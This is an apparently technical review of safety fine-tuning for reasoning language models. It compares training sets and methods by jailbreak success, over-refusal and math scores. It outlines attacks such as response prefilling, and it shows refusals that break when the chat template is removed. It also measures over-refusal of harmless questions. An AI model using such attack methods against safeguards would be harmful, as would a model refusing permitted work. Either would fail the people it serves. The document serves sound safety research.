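These models can evidently recognise many harmful requests from the prompt alone, but then stop refusing them when they reason. Switching reasoning off is not a solution, because it harms their performance in mathematics too much. Still, all three models solved at least 70% of MATH-500 without reasoning, so empty reasoning traces probably don't fully explain the 32B model's fall to 52.2% after No CoT training. For instance, it may also have refused some of the problems.

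Chen and colleagues also capped the length of the trace, which tests the effect of length without changing the teacher or the model. On StrongReject, attack success fell fairly steadily as they tightened the cap from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high down to 32 tokens and dropped sharply only when almost no trace was left. The WildJailbreak result suggests that a short trace alone gives little protection against disguised requests, although cutting a trace off is different from training a model to write a short one.

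Their training method, PreSafe, tries to make the model decide before it reasons. They first train a small classifier to predict whether a safe model would refuse a prompt, using decisions from the 7B model with reasoning off and from DeepSeek-V3. They then attach a simple predictor to the reasoning model's internal representation of the prompt. If *q* is the classifier's probability of refusal and *p* is the predictor's, the extra training loss is

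*L*_align = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. They add half of this to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so that training also changes how the model represents the prompt. The fine-tuning examples refuse harmful requests immediately and answer harmless ones with full reasoning. After training, they discard the classifier and the predictor.

PreSafe reduced attack success on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongReject and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak, as judged by a different model from the one used for the table above. The model's MATH-500 score hardly changed, at 90.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on immediate refusals, without PreSafe's extra loss, gave attack success rates of 11.2% and 53.6%. No CoT had much the same effect on this model in the first version of the Tsinghua study, helping with openly harmful requests but not with jailbreaks.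 A model can therefore learn to refuse immediately and keep its mathematical ability, but the 7B model seems to need more than examples of refusals to learn to refuse disguised requests.

The R1-Distill models may be an extreme case. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that can answer with or without extended reasoning and found that the effect of reasoning differed between model families. On SorryBench, a set of harmful requests that includes many jailbreaks, reasoning raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 21.9% for Qwen3-32B but lowered it from 14.9% to 12.3% for GLM-4.5-Air. Reasoning also helped OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models resist jailbreaks.

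Part of the apparent harm comes from Li, Zhen and colleagues counting a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer contained harmful material. Averaged over four models on SorryBench, attack success was 16.3% with reasoning and 9.3% without, but counting only the answers lowered the figure with reasoning to 10.8%. Whether the difference matters in practice depends largely on whether users can see the trace.

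Reasoning consistently helped against one kind of attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's response so that the model seems to have already agreed. On AdvBench, the strongest form of this attack never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B when the model reasoned at length, but succeeded 35.2% of the time when it did not. The final version of the Tsinghua study used only R1-Distill and Qwen3 models, for which reasoning tends to weaken safety. Its case for short traces may therefore be weaker for families such as GPT-OSS.

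## Setting the mix and measuring what safety costs

After writing the safety examples, a developer has to decide how many to use, how much harmless data to add and how hard to train. For the final version, Zhang and colleagues tested these choices on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their results support using about 1,000 safety examples, 100 harmless questions and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights. With 48 examples per update, one pass through the data takes about 23 updates.

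Too low a learning rate leaves the model unsafe, presumably because a few small updates barely change it. Too high a rate harms both safety and reasoning. The paper lists 5 × 10⁻⁶ twice among the tested rates, so one of the rates is unclear. Zhang and colleagues also seem to have chosen these settings using the same test questions as in their main results, which may slightly inflate those results.

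The Tsinghua CoAI team tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. All of the examples come from the same 200 harmful questions, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 mostly adds more disguised versions of those questions.

In the first version, 400 safety examples protected the 7B model about as well as 1,000. With Improved CoT, however, the model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 after training on 1,000 examples and 80.0% after training on 400. Less safety data should not make a model worse at mathematics, and the gap is far too large to be sampling error. It probably comes from variation between training runs, which could also explain the smaller differences below.

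### Adding harmless data

When Zhang and colleagues left out the 100 harmless questions, attack success on the 7B model fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but over-refusal reached 54.7%. With the questions included, over-refusal after Improved CoT was 6.7%. Each update contains four or five harmless examples on average, which is apparently enough to keep the model from refusing everything that looks dangerous.

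The first version used 4,000 mathematics problems instead, which also made it easier to balance safety against over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their learning-rate tests without these problems, over-refusal rose quickly with more training on Short CoT or Template CoT, but the lightest training left the model too vulnerable to attack. Over-refusal rose more slowly with Improved CoT. Reasoning scores were about the same with and without the mathematics problems, perhaps because 1,000 safety examples are too few to harm reasoning much.

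Part of this effect may come from reduced training. The first version used 64 examples per update, so removing the mathematics problems cut each pass from about 78 updates to 16. This reduction alone could explain why the gentlest setting no longer made the model safe.

Harmless data can also weaken protection against jailbreaks. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on STAR-1 with and without the accompanying harmless questions. On Qwen3-8B, adding them lowered average over-refusal across five benchmarks from 18.9% to 15.2%, but also lowered the average safety score from 91.2% to 84.7%. Most of the loss came from jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, the share of safe responses fell from 78.1% to 62.1%. The 4B and 14B models showed the same pattern. The best amount of harmless data therefore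 depends on whether the developer is more concerned about over-refusal or unsafe responses.

### The cost in reasoning and over-refusal

These are averages over the four models in each version, in percent, so the reasoning scores are only comparable within a column.

| Training set | Reasoning, final version | Over-refusal, final version | Reasoning, first version | Over-refusal, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
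| None | 64.8 | 2.0 | 51.8 | 1.9 |
| Default CoT | 64.0 | 1.9 | 50.9 | 4.5 |
| RealSafe CoT | 65.1 | 5.5 | 50.1 | 11.1 |
| Improved CoT | 62.7 | 7.5 | 51.2 | 13.6 |
| Short CoT | 63.7 | 6.9 | 48.5 | 15.7 |
| Template CoT | 64.1 | 9.4 | 48.6 | 22.0 |

Template CoT caused the most over-refusal in both versions. A model that has to compare every request with eight kinds of harm may find matches too easily, as it did when it classified software piracy as "illicit/violent".

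Zhang and colleagues describe reasoning as "largely unaffected" by the better safety sets. That is fair for the averages in the final version, which fall by at most 2.1 points, but less so for individual models. With Improved CoT, R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 5.3 points and Qwen3-14B lost 3.4, while the other two models barely changed on average. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the loss on Qwen3-14B could be chance, but the larger loss on Llama-8B is less likely to be.

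The baseline score for Llama-8B also has a problem. The final version gives the untuned model 63.8% on MATH-500, whereas DeepSeek reported 89.1% and Chen and colleagues measured 87.4%. The problem seems specific to the Llama model, since the study's 93.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is close to DeepSeek's 92.8%. If the same fault lowered the trained model's score, the 5.3-point loss could still be about right. If it affected only the untuned model, correcting it would raise the loss to nearly 14 points.

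Averaging the three reasoning tests can also hide losses. In the first version, Improved CoT hardly changed the average for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but the model's MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 85.6% while its LiveCodeBench score rose from 59.0% to 66.3%. The loss is more believable than the gain because MATH-500 is much more precise than LiveCodeBench. RealSafe CoT lowered the same model's MATH-500 score to 79.8%, whereas Short CoT and Template CoT each lowered it by less than 2 points, which modestly supports using short traces.

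*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger drop in reasoning scores after training s1.1-32B on safety data alone. The model's average on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% after training on SafeChain, and to 32.5% after training on a set of refusals that all contained the same very short thought. But the refusals also cut its rate of harmful responses much further, from 60.4% to 0.8%, compared with 30.8% for SafeChain.

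The first version of the Tsinghua study suggests that the s1.1 models lose reasoning ability more easily because they learned to reason from so few examples. The results fit this explanation quite well. Template CoT lowered the average reasoning score of s1.1-3B from 23.9% to 18.6% and that of s1.1-14B from 51.2% to 43.4%, but left both R1-Distill models almost unchanged. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Llama-8B is also an R1-Distill model and still lost ability in the study's final version.

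### Comparison with released safety models

Zhang and colleagues also compared Improved CoT with two sets of released models, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, which other groups had trained from the same R1-Distill models. The first version gives these results, in percent:

| Model | Safety examples | Reasoning | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1, 7B | 1,000 | 58.9 | 18.7 | 34.0 |
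| RealSafe-R1, 7B | 15,000 | 58.3 | 3.3 | 36.0 |
| Improved CoT, 7B | 1,000 | 61.6 | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| STAR-1, 32B | 1,000 | 70.6 | 19.3 | 12.4 |
| RealSafe-R1, 32B | 15,000 | 72.3 | 5.3 | 16.0 |
| Improved CoT, 32B | 1,000 | 73.4 | 5.3 | 15.2 |

Improved CoT was about as safe as RealSafe-R1 with a fifteenth of the safety examples, although it also used 4,000 mathematics problems. It over-refused less than RealSafe-R1 only at 7B.

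The final version makes that advantage look bigger, with 6.7% for Improved CoT against the same 34% and 36% for the other 7B models. This comparison is probably unfair. The Improved CoT model had trained on 100 XSTest questions, and the released models' rates seem to come from a different test. Those rates are identical to the ones in the first version, and the larger STAR-1 model's 12.4% would require 18.6 refusals out of 150 questions but is exactly 31 out of 250. Zhang and colleagues therefore probably carried the figures over from the earlier test, which used 250 questions and cut responses off at 256 tokens. The first version's 13.6% is the better figure to compare with 34% and 36%.

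Later tests of the same 7B models gave similar results for STAR-1 but not for RealSafe-R1. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal of 30% for STAR-1 and 74% for RealSafe-R1 on 100 XSTest questions. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same two lead authors, reported 30% and 61%. The 256-token limit in the Tsinghua test may have hidden some of RealSafe-R1's refusals, as well as some of Improved CoT's.

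### Transfer to other models

Three later papers, including *DeShortcut-Align* and *SAVeR²*, raise more general doubts about supervised fine-tuning for safety. None retrained a model on the Tsinghua datasets. They mostly used STAR-1, so they test the method rather than the examples that Zhang and colleagues wrote.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared fine-tuning on three public safety datasets with reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts, where a separate model supplied the rewards. The table shows the percentage of harmful AIR-Bench prompts each model refused and its score on AIME 2024. Higher is better for both.

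| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIR-Bench | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 46.3 | 40 | 74.2 |
| SafeChain | 25 | 42.6 | 29 | 67.6 |
| R2D-R1 | 41 | 39.6 | 43 | 60.1 |
| STAR-1 | 59 | 46.9 | 51 | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66 | 49.5 | 58 | 75.2 |

The choice of training set mattered more than the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe and worse at mathematics, while fine-tuning on STAR-1 came fairly close to reinforcement learning on both measures. This supports the Tsinghua study's main premise that how the examples are written matters a great deal.

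Fine-tuning transferred poorly to IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, which has a different architecture. On AttaQ, which scores responses to adversarial questions from 0 to 1, fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by 0.39 and Granite's by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score but still had room to improve, since the 7B model overtook it. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits models derived from DeepSeek-R1 because R1 wrote its responses. In support, they found that the 7B model predicted the least likely tokens in the STAR-1 examples better than Granite did.

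The same problem could affect Improved CoT, which R1 also generated. But those examples worked well on Qwen3-14B, which was not distilled from R1, so they can transfer to at least one other model family.

Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were about the next token after words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a line of reasoning may branch. They used the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ is the probability of token *j*. On mathematics problems, entropy fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after fine-tuning on STAR-1, but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning limits exploration and so harms reasoning. But the fine-tuned model did slightly better on AIME than the untuned one, so the lower entropy did no visible harm there. Their main comparison also didn't test jailbreak attacks or over-refusal, and a model can score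 well on AIR-Bench by refusing too much.

### Refusals tied to keywords and format

A model may learn to refuse because of superficial features of a prompt. Liu and colleagues studied two such features, sensitive words such as "exploit" and the chat template, which is the markers that show a model where the user's message begins and ends. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 STAR-1 prompts, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B resisted 99.0% of StrongReject-based attacks with the chat template in place, but only 77.7% without it. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 0% to 56%.

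To find the words that mattered, they masked each token *xᵢ* of a harmful prompt in turn and measured the change in the probability of a known refusal:

*S*(*xᵢ*) = | (1/|*A*|) Σ [log π(*yₜ* | *x* without *xᵢ*) − log π(*yₜ* | *x*)] |,

where the sum runs over the tokens *yₜ* of the refusal, *A* is the set of those tokens, and π is the model's probability for a token given the prompt, the reasoning trace and the refusal so far. GPT-4o then wrote harmless questions containing the highest-scoring words, and DeepSeek-R1 answered them. This produced 627 extra training examples. To reduce the dependence on format, the researchers also trained the model to give the same refusal when it could not attend to the template.

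With both changes, over-refusal on XSTest was 39%, and the average loss of protection without the template shrank from 12.8 points to 3.6. Adding only the harmless questions lowered over-refusal further, to 34%, but the share of WildJailbreak attacks the model resisted fell from 84.8% to 76.0%. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off.

Ordinary fine-tuning looks worse in Liu and colleagues' results than in the Tsinghua study, partly because they trained much more intensively. They made five passes with eight examples per update, or about 600 updates, at twice the learning rate that Zhang and colleagues recommend. They also added no harmless data to the ordinary version. The result for templates is more troubling, because the Tsinghua study did not test its models without templates and would have missed this weakness.

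Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B three times with different random seeds, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. With ordinary fine-tuning, over-refusal on XSTest stayed between 37% and 40%, but the share of WildJailbreak attacks the model resisted ranged from 79.2% to 87.2%.

### Removing the reasoning cost

Sun and colleagues tried to keep safety training from damaging reasoning in the first place. Their method, SAVeR², uses reinforcement learning on safety prompts and reasoning problems together. For each update, it computes one gradient for safety, *g*ₛ, and one for reasoning, *g*ᵣ. A gradient shows how to change the weights to improve the model on one goal. If the two gradients conflict, their inner product is negative, and a step towards safety would make reasoning worse. The method then removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

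*g̃*ₛ = *g*ₛ − [min(0, ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩) / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²] *g*ᵣ.

If the two gradients don't conflict, the minimum is zero and the safety gradient is unchanged. If they do, the corrected gradient is at right angles to the reasoning gradient, so a very small step towards safety should not harm reasoning. Some damage is still possible because real steps are not infinitely small and the reasoning gradient is computed from a limited set of problems.

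R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 65.5% over five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge before safety training and 64.8% after SAVeR², compared with 61.5% for the released STAR-1 model. SAVeR² therefore avoided most of the loss, but the LiveCodeBench score still fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Leaving out the correction lowered the MATH-500 score from 93.1% to 90.6%, which suggests that the correction helps a little.

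STAR-1 appears to reduce performance more here than it did for Jia and colleagues, probably because the tests differ. The largest losses here were in programming and general knowledge, while Jia and colleagues tested mathematics and science. Two of the three reasoning tests in the Tsinghua study are mathematics, so that study might also have missed some of the loss.

The best safety and reasoning scores for SAVeR² also seem to come from a version that refuses far too many harmless questions. The headline safety scores match those of the version trained without harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and that version refused 42% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Adding the lookalike questions to training cut that to 10% and lowered resistance to WildJailbreak from 98.4% to 95.6%, a much smaller loss than Wang and colleagues saw with fine-tuning.
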